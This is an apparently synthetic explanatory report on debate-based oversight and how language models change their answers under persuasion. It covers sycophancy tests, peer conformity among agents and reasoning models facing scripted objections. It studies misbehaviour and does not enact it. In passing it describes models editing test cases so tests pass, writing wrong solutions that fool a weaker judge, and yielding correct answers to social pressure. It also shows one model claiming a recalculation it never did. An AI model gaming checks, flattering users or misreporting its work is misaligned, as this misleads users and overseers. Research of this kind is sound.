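# Robustness of AI Model Positions under Persuasion in Debate-Based Oversight

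## What is debate-based oversight, and why does it matter whether a model holds its position?

Debate-based oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems. Models argue over a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, uses the argument to decide which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems whose work people can no longer check unaided. Researchers have since tried it with human debaters and with language models. Every version depends on whether and how the participants' answers change during the argument.

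### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Developers train language models partly on feedback. People, or models standing in for them, rate outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. This requires raters who can tell good work from bad. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how well people can judge them. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. Other tasks are too hard for people to perform, but they can still assess the result, such as when a simulated robot does a backflip. For still harder questions, even a fully explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice.

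Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that feedback from raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones will likely teach a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives an example from programming. In training environments with small configuration mistakes, models often edit the test cases so that the tests always pass, instead of solving the actual problem. A supervisor who looks only at the test results will reward this cheating. Scalable oversight is the search for a remedy through training methods that use the abilities of AI systems to help people supervise those same systems accurately.

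### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues begin with the idea that a second AI could point out flaws the judge would miss. The second AI may be wrong about a flaw, so the first needs a chance to reply, and its reply may be open to attack in turn. The researchers turn this exchange into a zero-sum game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, though their answers may agree. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to reward whichever agent said the most useful true thing. A model trains by playing both sides many times, and once in use it can answer without holding a debate.

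"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back to Bali. The debate continues until one side can't think of anything else that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

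After four statements this judge has changed position twice and could have felt certain at any point, so the debate does not stop when the judge feels ready to decide. The debaters have much less freedom to change position. If Alice had answered Bob's suggestion of Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this restriction is unnatural in human conversation, where both sides learn as they go. They accept it because a debate can stay short only if each side picks its best line of argument and keeps to it.

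An example from arithmetic shows why a fixed position matters. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to about a million. The judge can check whether one number is prime, but can't check a million. Alice gives a total for the whole range and another for its lower half. If the overall total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob names that half. They divide it again, and after about twenty rounds the dispute has shrunk to a single number, which the judge checks. The procedure works because Alice can't revise the totals she has already given. If she could, Bob could never pin down the false count.

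Complexity theory classes problems by the computing resources they need. A judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) calculation can settle problems in the class NP by checking one proposed answer, with no opponent to criticise it. With perfect debaters and enough rounds, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe is much larger. Irving and colleagues offer this result only as an analogy for what human judges and real models might do.

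### The assumption about lies

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, both sides should do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question, and the 2018 paper includes one small experiment on it.

In one experiment, two debaters saw a handwritten digit, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the debaters chose. On six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, it was right 74.4% of the time if any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar, and 88.9% if the liar had to name one false digit in advance and stick to it. With four pixels, requiring the liar to commit raised accuracy from 59.7% to 85.2%. So a large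 part of the benefit came from holding the liar to a stated position. This is weak evidence about arguments in ordinary language, because the debaters were search programs that had full access to the judge and could not misreport a pixel.

Later work has found that debate can fail on obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate with a feasible amount of computation. Under the classic rules, a debater who cannot point to the flaw loses, so the false argument wins. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats solving this problem as a condition for relying on debate. It also assumes that the human judgements used in training reward correct answers reliably enough. That assumption is not trivial because, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out, exposing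 a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent sign that debate can work in training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones stayed stable for much longer. In early runs without a word limit, however, the critic won almost every time by writing at length.

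### Judged debate, peer debate and consultancy

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes two designs that are both called "debate". In judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a separate judge decides between them. In peer debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and may revise their own, with no separate judge.

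Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran judged debates in a form that many later experiments follow. Both debaters read a short story that the judge does not read. The experimenters assign each debater one of two answers to a question about the story. The debaters argue for three rounds, and a tool marks which of their quotations match the text word for word. One debate was about a character called Teena, who goes on a hike with her neighbour Eddie. The correct answer was that they look for uranium, find none and eat lunch, and the wrong answer was that Eddie teaches her about isotopes during the hike. The debater with the wrong answer quoted a passage in which Eddie explains isotopes. Its opponent replied that this happens at dinner, well after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking him for the explanation.

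Khan and colleagues remark that a single advocate could easily have found convincing quotations for either answer. Debate is usually compared with this single-advocate setup, called consultancy, in which the judge questions one expert who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, where a supervisor faces one unreliable expert and has no opponent to expose it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same situation.

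Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the coin toss makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. So they also studied open versions, in which the consultant, or one of the two debaters, argues for the answer it would have given anyway.

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses peer debate to improve the group's own answers, not to help an outside supervisor. Each model first answers alone. It then receives the others' answers with a request to update its own, and this step repeats. In one example, the models had to count the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One model answered 225 and the other gave the correct total, 595 (175 + 140 + 280). After reading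 the other solution, the first model accepted that there were 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It answered 595 in the next round.

### What firmness means in each role

A debater, a judge or a peer can therefore change its position, and the desired behaviour is different for each.

A debater should keep to its side because the judge needs the strongest case for each answer. If the debater with the correct answer concedes, the judge is left with an argument for the wrong one. Khan and colleagues instructed any debater that had accidentally conceded something to rewrite its argument and defend its answer firmly. This firmness does not show that an answer is true, because one debater in each pair has been told to defend a false one. The original debate proposal gives agents more freedom in choosing a side. Neither has to lie, and both may argue for the same answer. Elasky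 and colleagues likewise let a critic agree or disagree with the answer under discussion, but neither participant may switch sides once the speeches begin.

A judge should move only towards the truth, resisting a skilful false case when their initial answer is right and abandoning that answer when it is wrong and the evidence is good. Judges can also stop a debate too early. In a third of the mistakes that Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge had ended the session after a single round or immediately after changing answer, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's latest reasoning. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after successive statements. If each new statement is still changing that opinion at the end, the debate has not worked. Elasky and colleagues want judges to treat a critic's words as claims to verify and not as testimony to summarise.

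A model in a debate should change its answer only in response to a better argument. The number of other models that hold an answer may be some evidence for it, but if models simply join the larger side, their debate adds little to a vote. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that when groups of three began split two to one and ended unanimous, they mostly settled on the majority's initial answer, which was sometimes wrong. Du and colleagues had already noticed that their models were rather "agreeable", and that prompts encouraging them to be more "stubborn" led to longer debates and better final answers. It can be hard to tell whether a model was persuaded or just went along. In the treasure chest example, the model that had answered 560 says in its last message that it agrees with the other solution, but gives no new calculation. It may have found its mistake with the emeralds, or it may just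 have deferred to the other model.

### What counts as a model's position

In this report, a model's position is the answer or stance it gives when asked at a given point. It is a recorded output and need not be a lasting belief. For example, a model assigned to defend Bali in a debate might well recommend Alaska if asked outside the debate.

Many current systems are reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In the debates of Kenton and colleagues (2026), the judge and the opponent see only a model's response, not the reasoning before it. A model can therefore accept an objection and then reject it without anyone else in the debate seeing a change.

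Language models are also commonly stateless when developers call them through a programming interface, meaning they keep nothing between calls. Developers following Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* resend the whole conversation with each request, unless they use a trial feature that stores it. The earlier replies they send under the model's name need not have come from the model. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each request as "independent and stateless". A debater in round three has access to its round-one answer only if the protocol includes that answer in its prompt.

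### Why neither stubbornness nor flexibility is good in itself

For a judge or a peer, what a change is worth depends on where it started.

| | Stayed | Moved |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at the start** | Correct answer kept | Harmful flip: right becomes wrong |
| **Wrong at the start** | Error kept | Beneficial flip: wrong becomes right |

With more than two possible answers, a model can also switch from one wrong answer to another, such as from 225 gems to 560. The table also doesn't show why a peer changed its answer. A peer that found its own mistake and a peer that copied a majority that happened to be right both belong in the lower right-hand cell.

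A model that never changes its answers makes no harmful or beneficial flips, so its accuracy stays the same. If a model does change its answers, the effect on its accuracy depends on how often it was right to begin with. Let *p* be the share of questions it first answers correctly, *h* the share of those correct answers that it then loses, and *b* the share of its wrong answers that it corrects. Its accuracy changes by (1 − *p*)*b* − *ph*. If a model starts with 80 right answers out of 100 and switches 10% of both its right and its wrong answers to the opposite answer, it loses eight correct answers and gains two. At the same rates, a model that starts with 50 right answers ends with 50, and one that starts with 20 ends with 26. The model that starts with 80 improves only if it corrects its errors at more than four times the rate at which it abandons correct answers.

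A single accuracy figure hides most of this movement, since eight losses and eight gains leave it unchanged. To measure losses and gains separately, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, arranged for about half of their judges to begin with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one, and then counted the reversals in each direction.

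## How do persuasion tests show that a position changed, and why?

Researchers need at least two answers to the same question from the same participant to count reversals in each direction, as Carro and colleagues did. In a persuasion test, they record a model's answer, apply pressure or argument, and record its answer again. If the two answers differ, the position changed. Explaining the change is harder, because language models often change their answers when someone just asks again.

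### The parts of a test

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured it by replaying short transcripts to eleven models. Each transcript contains a question, an earlier answer and one line from a user, and the model then answers again. One question describes a person who pours water on an open wound to clean it. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 called this morally acceptable in all 21 trial runs. When the user disagreed with fair confidence, Sonnet 5 changed its answer to "wrong". When the researchers deleted only the user's line, it answered "acceptable" again.

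This example has a first answer, pressure, a second answer and a control, which is the replay without the user's line. To score the test, Huang and Zhang subtract the share of answers that change without the line from the share that change with it. On some arithmetic problems, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers with no objection. Without a control, those changes would have counted as yielding.

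A single answer is weak evidence of a model's initial position, because models generate answers partly at random. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked each question 50 or 100 times before applying any pressure. They measured the spread of the answers as entropy, H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), where p(a) is the share of samples that chose answer a. H is 0 if every sample agrees and 1 if the samples split evenly between two answers. They then suggested a new, wrong answer. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched to it in 7.0% of cases where H had been 0 and in 77.2% of cases where H had been above 0.

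Guo and colleagues call the first kind of switch "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to training on human feedback. Their experiment compares levels of uncertainty, not methods of training, so this cause remains an inference. But they show that a raw switch rate combines two situations that need different remedies. Huang and Zhang found a similar pattern, in which an objection had a nearly 40 percentage point larger effect on questions where a model's own trial answers were divided than on those where they were unanimous.

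Test results also depend on how the pressure is worded. *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) used eight follow-up lines, from "Are you sure?" to claims that an expert or most people disagree. Some of these lines name an alternative answer and others only express doubt. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) showed how this difference can make a comparison misleading. It re-examined SycEval, a benchmark that had found that models yield more when a user objects before the model answers than when the user objects afterwards. In SycEval's two mildest versions, only the early objection named an alternative answer, so the new study added a late objection that also names one. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. Once both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three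 of five comparisons.

Models also differ in which kind of pressure moves them. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini changed its moral verdicts 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control when a user stated the opposite opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. Haiku 4.5 moved more under the mild dispute (21.7 points) than under the opinion (13.1). Huang and Zhang ranked ten models by how much each kind of pressure moved them and found almost no correlation between the two rankings.

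The way a test collects the second answer can also affect the result. Under pressure, many models shifted towards "no" on yes-or-no questions, whether they were asked if an action was wrong or if it was acceptable. These two "no" answers express opposite verdicts, so a test with only one phrasing will count some of this drift as a change of position. When Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about answer format from the objection into the original question, one small model gave way 19.0 points more often on the same 36 questions, and another 7.8 points less often.

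### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is the raw flip rate, the share of answers that change between the two measurements. When a question has a right answer, researchers can also separately count harmful and beneficial flips, which Gupta and colleagues call "regressive" and "progressive".

The direction of a model's changes matters as well as their frequency. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic test, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 both had high flip rates, but only Sonnet 4.6's flips improved its answers. Under pressure, Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones. It wrote out numerical work in 15% of its control replies but in 70–91% of its replies to four of the six civil objections, and most of the replies with written work ended on the correct side. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any calculation, and it gave up right answers more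 often than wrong ones when a user stated the opposite opinion. In one reply it announced a recalculation, showed none and gave a new wrong value.

Tests with several rounds of pressure need a measure that takes account of timing. Suppose a model's first answer is right and a user then challenges it four times. One model stays right for three rounds and fails in the fourth, giving the record 1, 1, 1, 0. Another fails at once and then recovers, giving 0, 1, 1, 1. Both have an average accuracy of 75% over the four rounds. Li and colleagues separate them with position-weighted consistency:

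f(s) = Σ sᵢγⁱ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the answer in round i is right and 0 otherwise, the first challenge is round 0, and γ is a number between 0 and 1/2. With γ = 0.4, the four rounds have weights of 1, 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064.

| Record | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0 | 1.56 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 | 0.624 |

Because γ is below 1/2, each round counts more than all later rounds combined. A model with the record 1, 0, 0, 0 scores 1, which is higher than the 0.624 of the model that failed once and recovered. This weighting may suit an application in which a user acts on the first reply to a challenge, but it suits peer debate less well because the group uses the last answers, which have the least weight.

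Li and colleagues also record the round in which correctness first changes, which is the fourth round in the first record above and the first round in the second. Both measures apply only to questions that the model answered correctly at the start. A model that never changed an answer would get the highest possible score for position-weighted consistency, so this measure can't show whether a model is open to correction. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) later applied it to nine reasoning models over eight rounds in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*.

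### How often models change without peers

In peer debate, the pressure comes from other models' answers, so the matching control is to let a model answer again without seeing them. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment built around this control. Five copies of GPT-4o each answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, eight of which lacked second-round data, leaving 1,040 questions and 5,200 agent-question pairs.

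Each agent then answered again in three separate conditions, starting from its first answer each time. In the self-reflection condition, the prompt contained that answer and an instruction to reconsider. The stance-only condition added the four other agents' answers, and the full-reasoning condition also included their explanations.

With no peer information, 1,923 of the 5,200 answers changed, or 37.0%. The rate is high partly because the sample contains only questions on which copies of the same model had disagreed. Seeing the peers' answers raised the rate to 46.9%, and seeing their reasoning raised it to 50.6%. A study without this no-peer control could have attributed the whole 46.9% to peer influence.

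Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer in the self-reflection condition and switched to a peer's answer in the stance-only condition. Of the 3,277 pairs that were stable without peers, 960 (29.3%) met this definition. In another 487, the agent kept its answer in both conditions but switched to a peer's answer when it could read the reasoning. The agent never changed its answer in 1,687 pairs, and the remaining 143 fit none of these patterns.

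| When the answer changed | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no peer information | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Only after seeing peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only after reading peers' reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

The 29.3% and 46.9% rates have different denominators, so subtracting the control rate from 46.9% does not give 29.3%. It gives 9.9 points, a net difference that combines changes in opposite directions. Of the 1,923 answers that changed without peers, 581 stayed the same when the agent could see the others' answers. Another 1,094 changed only when it could see them. Seeing peers' answers may therefore have prevented some changes and caused others.

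Chance probably explains part of both numbers. Hao and colleagues ran GPT-4o at temperature 0, which should make its outputs vary least, but when they repeated identical first-round calls on another benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, 22.4% of the paired responses disagreed. An agent that kept its answer in a single control call might therefore have changed it in the next one, with or without peers, and matched a peer's answer by chance. Repeating the control several times for each pair would give a better estimate of how many of the 960 switches peers caused.

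The control's results also depend on how the instruction is worded. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. A control should therefore use the same instruction as the peer condition, as it did in the main experiment. Hao and colleagues tested only one round. In a control for a longer debate, the model should continue for the same number of rounds without input from its peers.

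Differences between models are even larger. On the MMLU-Pro questions where a model's own copies disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without peers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. When Qwen3-Plus saw its peers' answers, that rate fell to 47.8%, so peers appear to have made an unstable model more stable overall. Without the no-peer control, the 47.8% would make Qwen3-Plus look about as easily swayed by peers as GPT-4o.

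### Whether the peers helped

A wrong agent can copy a correct answer only if some peer has one. Of the 1,811 agents in Hao and colleagues' main sample that were wrong and stable without peers, 891 had no correct peer. Correct agents also tended to have more peers who agreed with them. The researchers therefore left out wrong agents with no correct peer and adjusted the rest so that both groups had equal support for their first answers. After this adjustment, about 24% of correct agents switched to a wrong answer when they saw only their peers' answers, and 33% of wrong agents switched to the correct one. This is some evidence that GPT-4o was responding to more than the number of peers behind each answer.

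Isolated agents did worse. A correct agent with no peer on its side switched to a wrong peer's answer in 68.4% of cases after seeing only the answers, and in 95.9% after reading the reasoning. There were only 98 such cases, but they are where it matters most to the group that a member keeps its answer.

In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues controlled the peers' answers. They chose 250 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and did not correct on its own, then varied how many peers gave the correct answer.

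| Correct peers out of four | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

Only the first step isolates the effect of having a correct answer available. In both of the first two conditions, three peers shared one wrong answer, and the experimenters changed only the fourth peer, which raised accuracy by 8.4 points. The later steps also broke up the wrong majority and then created a correct one, so the increases to 61.2% and then 89.2% may largely reflect the number of supporters. A model that always joined the larger side would also do badly with one correct peer and well with three.

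Peers' explanations can persuade even when they contain no reasons. Hao and colleagues took 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, told it that its earlier answer had been correct, and showed it a single peer with a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases when it saw the answer alone. The rate rose to 78.2% when the peer added generic text, such as a claim that the option fit the overall context of the question, and to 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, was less likely to adopt the wrong answer when it came with the generic text than when it came alone. All three models tested adopted the wrong answer most often when they saw the false arguments. These were longer than the other messages, so length may account for some of their effect.

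Peer reasoning made the group's majority vote no more accurate than self-reflection did. Individual accuracy on the disputed questions rose from 36.9% at first to 42.2% after self-reflection and 45.9% after full peer reasoning. But over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions. Compared with self-reflection, full peer reasoning corrected 107 of the group's answers and made another 107 wrong, while using 57% more tokens, the units of text that models process. This result comes from a single round among copies of one model, and a group of different models might benefit more from sharing their reasoning.

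Hao and colleagues also tried to prevent bad conformity by instructing agents to change their first answer only if they could identify a concrete reason why it was wrong. With this instruction, accuracy rose by 14.6 points among the fifth of agents most at risk of a harmful switch, but these agents came from a group selected partly for having correct first answers. In practice, nobody knows in advance which agents are right. When the researchers instead selected the fifth of all agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer, harmful switches fell by 1.4 points and beneficial ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The researchers could predict fairly well which agents would switch, but much less well which switches would do harm.

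### Agreement in words and changes in answers

Hao and colleagues used questions with right answers and compared the options that agents chose. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, used opinion questions and compared what models wrote to one another with the options they chose. Committees of two or three models debated 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Each committee consisted of copies of one model, different models from one family, or models from three developers. Before each reply, a model received a friendly instruction to look for common ground, a hostile instruction to stress-test every position, or no instruction about tone. It then wrote its reply, labelled how far it agreed with its peer, chose a survey option and explained its position. The other members saw only the reply.

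Qian analysed these debates in five layers. The first layer is the models' self-reported agreement. They labelled 70.7–96.3% of their replies "strongly agree" under friendly instructions, depending on the committee, compared with 9.5–19.3% under hostile instructions. The second layer tests whether the replies support these labels. A model from outside the committees read the replies without seeing the labels or the tone instructions, and gave the same label in 81.8–92.2% of cases. So the hostile instructions changed what the models wrote as well as how they labelled it.

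The third layer records whether a model changed its answer from one turn to the next. In two-member debates, models switched options in only 4.1–5.2% of comparisons. The switches were concentrated in turns where a peer had objected and the model then strongly agreed. In those turns, models switched every time in the same-model and same-family committees and 55% of the time in the mixed ones, though each figure is based on 20 turns or fewer.

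A model might become less sure of a position without giving it up, and the fourth layer tests for such shifts. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and Qian could read these probabilities for two of the models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. The probability of the option a model already held stayed above 90% on average and barely moved. Qian also had each model rate its own earlier statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), either after reading its peer's argument or after reading neutral filler of about the same length, to control for the effect of reading more text. When both sides were mildly disagreeing, Qwen3.8-27B's average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after an argument. Inkling's rating hardly changed. One limitation is that Qian switched off the models' reasoning for these readings, whereas both models had reasoned before replying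 in the debate.

In the fifth layer, Qian compared each model's first answer with its last. The models chose the same option both times in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons, depending on the committee.

A model can change its reasons without changing its answer, as one debate shows. Inkling and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra both completely disagreed that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Under a hostile instruction, Terra criticised two of Inkling's reasons, including the claim that university is a fundamental right, but labelled its reply "strongly agree" because it shared the conclusion. Inkling accepted both criticisms, rewrote its explanation and kept its answer. Counting objections would make this debate look lively, even though no answer changed.

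The stability may partly reflect how little the models disagreed to begin with. Even with no instruction about tone, they strongly agreed with 64.7–92.4% of the messages they received. Qian therefore ran a further test, privately instructing one model to oppose its peer's conclusion. The peer's strong agreement fell from 50.0% of replies to 6.3%, but opposition alone had little effect on how often it changed its option (7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates).

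These rates are far below the 37% that Hao and colleagues found without any peers, but the two studies are hard to compare. Hao and colleagues selected questions on which copies of GPT-4o had already disagreed, and each agent saw its previous answer without the reasoning behind it. Qian used newer models, did not select questions for disagreement, and kept the models' earlier replies in the prompt. Qian also did not test how often models switched when they chose again without a peer, so some of the few switches may not be due to debate.

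### What a changed answer cannot show about belief

A model can choose a new option without changing its view of the subject. In another of Qian's debates, the question was whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Terra first chose "not a moral issue", arguing that an orientation harms no one and that same-sex relationships should meet the same standards as any others. Inkling argued that people would ordinarily take the question to be about relationships and social acceptance. Terra found this persuasive and switched to "morally acceptable", mainly because it now read the question differently. Its account of orientation and relationships stayed much the same.

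An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because a model may keep a position just because the prompt contains it. In some of their replays, Huang and Zhang replaced a model's own answer with one that it gave only in a minority of trial runs. Without pressure, the models returned to their usual answer only about half as often as they would have if they had ignored the planted text, and even less often when the planted answer came with a paragraph of reasons. The models were partly keeping whatever answer was in the transcript.

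A model's written reasons cannot establish on their own why it changed its position. Sonnet 4.6's calculations are good evidence that it reached a correct result, but Haiku 4.5 could produce a reply that reported a recalculation but did not contain one. Huang and Zhang note that they measure the text of replies, not the mechanisms inside the models. Token probabilities have the same limit because, as Qian points out, they describe a model's next answer in a particular context and not a lasting belief.

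Researchers can test whether a model gives the same answer under new wording, in a new conversation or against a different opponent. If it does, they can predict its behaviour with more confidence. They would still not know whether the model believes the answer, because a model that had merely learned to give it in all those settings would get the same results.

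## Do reasoning models keep correct answers under pressure?

When a user says that its answer is wrong, a reasoning model can work through the problem again before replying, and a sound derivation should give the same result the second time. Most reasoning models keep correct answers better than models that reply at once when the objections are scripted, although in the largest comparison two of nine kept fewer correct answers than the older GPT-4o. There is less evidence about how they respond to a well-made false argument, which an opponent in a debate would produce.

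### Eight rounds of scripted objections

In 2026, Li and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on 700 multiple-choice questions in subjects from algebra to law. Whenever a model's first answer was right, they sent it eight messages, one per round, in random order. They used the same kinds of messages as *Firm or Fickle?*, including two that named a wrong answer, one that said the user felt misled, and one that called the answer stupid. None gave a reason to think the answer was wrong.

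| Model | First answers correct | Average accuracy over eight rounds | Correct answers lost at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 98.9% | 5.7% |
| Grok-3 | 85.3% | 97.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 96.3% | 13.2% |
| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 97.1% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4% | 96.5% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9% | 95.0% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 89.9% | 40.4% |
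| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o (baseline) | 78.1% | 91.3% | not given |

The last two columns cover only questions a model initially answered correctly. The final column is calculated from the study's counts of how each model's answers changed over the eight rounds.

Eight of the nine models had higher position-weighted consistency than GPT-4o, but the differences were small (0.12 to 0.40 standard deviations). The exception was Claude 4.5. Its first answer was correct more often than any other model's, but it was the worst at keeping correct answers and abandoned more than half of them at least once, though often only temporarily. On 173 questions it was wrong for two or more rounds before returning to the right answer, and on another 94 it switched between right and wrong at least three times.

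DeepSeek-R1 is among the eight only because the score gives more weight to earlier rounds. Its average accuracy was lower than GPT-4o's, but most of its losses came late. Its accuracy fell from 98.3% after the first message to 86.3% after the eighth. A measure based on final answers would rank DeepSeek-R1 much lower.

Li and colleagues note that several models were more accurate under pressure than at first, and suggest that these models used the extra rounds to correct errors. The higher accuracy isn't evidence of this, because the later rounds leave out every question the model first got wrong. GPT-5.1's 98.9% accuracy under pressure, for example, covers only the 578 questions it first answered correctly.

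The comparison also can't show that reasoning caused the improvement, because the nine models differ from GPT-4o in age, size and training as well as in whether they reason. Two of the nine did worse than GPT-4o on average.

### Which objections worked

Suggesting a specific wrong answer produced the highest or second-highest flip rate in every model. Grok-4.1 correctly chose skin as the largest organ in the human body, but switched to the liver when the user suggested it. It explained that the liver is the largest internal organ, although the question had not mentioned internal organs. The claim of expertise was the least effective message overall. Claude 4.5 was especially likely to change its answer when told that most people disagreed. In one case it named Mars as the Red Planet, then switched to Venus, citing the supposed consensus.

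Li and colleagues sort the failures into five modes. They count 338 cases of "self-doubt", 337 of "social conformity", 278 of "emotional susceptibility", 239 of "reasoning fatigue" and 155 of "suggestion hijacking". Four of these names mainly record which message came before the failure rather than why the model failed. Self-doubt covers two of the eight messages (169 failures per message), social conformity three (112), emotional susceptibility two (139) and suggestion hijacking one (155). By this count, suggesting a wrong answer caused nearly as many failures as plainly expressing doubt, even though suggestion hijacking is the rarest mode.

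Reasoning fatigue is meant to describe a model reasoning worse in later rounds. For all nine models, however, the number of fatigue cases equals the number of questions on which the model kept switching between right and wrong answers, so the label redescribes the switching without explaining it. Grok-4.1's accuracy fell from 98.3% in the fifth round to 91.5% in the sixth, but was back at 98.3% in the eighth. This looks more like a response to particular messages than a gradual decline.

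### Why confidence scores did not help

If a model's confidence showed which of its answers were right, it could keep the confident ones and reconsider the others. In earlier work on models without extended reasoning, Li and co-workers found that inserting confidence scores into the conversation history made accuracy more stable. The method did not help the reasoning models.

The researchers computed confidence from the probabilities that a model assigned to the tokens of its answer line. Confidence averaged 93.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and its correlation with correctness was 0.07, too weak to distinguish from chance. Li and colleagues suggest that long reasoning makes a model highly confident whether or not its answer is right. A simpler explanation may be that a model has usually written a chain of reasoning that ends in its answer before it writes the answer line, so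 the tokens are easy to predict even if the reasoning contains a mistake.

With GPT-5.1, average accuracy was 98.50% without confidence scores, 98.29% with scores taken from the answer line, and 98.88% with random numbers in place of those scores. The researchers find it striking that random numbers did best, but the three results are within 0.6 percentage points of one another, and the model had little room to improve. The results are better evidence that the real scores didn't help than that random numbers did.

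The correlation may also be based on only one model. Li and colleagues split the questions by confidence into three groups of 193, for a total of 579, which is almost exactly the number that GPT-5.1 first answered correctly. In the least confident group, 9.3% of answers flipped, compared with 6.2% in the most confident group, a difference of about six questions.

Despite this result, other measures of confidence may still predict yielding. The spread of a model's repeated answers predicted it well in Guo and colleagues' experiment, but Li and colleagues did not test that measure.

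### Comparing the same model with and without reasoning

Some models can run with or without a thinking mode, which allows a fairer comparison. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had one model send another a message arguing for a wrong answer to an exam question that the second model had answered correctly. Across three models with an optional thinking mode, turning it on in the model receiving the message lowered the rate of successful persuasion by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The reduction was 10.4 points when the message also included the persuader's thinking text. Telling ordinary models to think step by step had a smaller protective effect.

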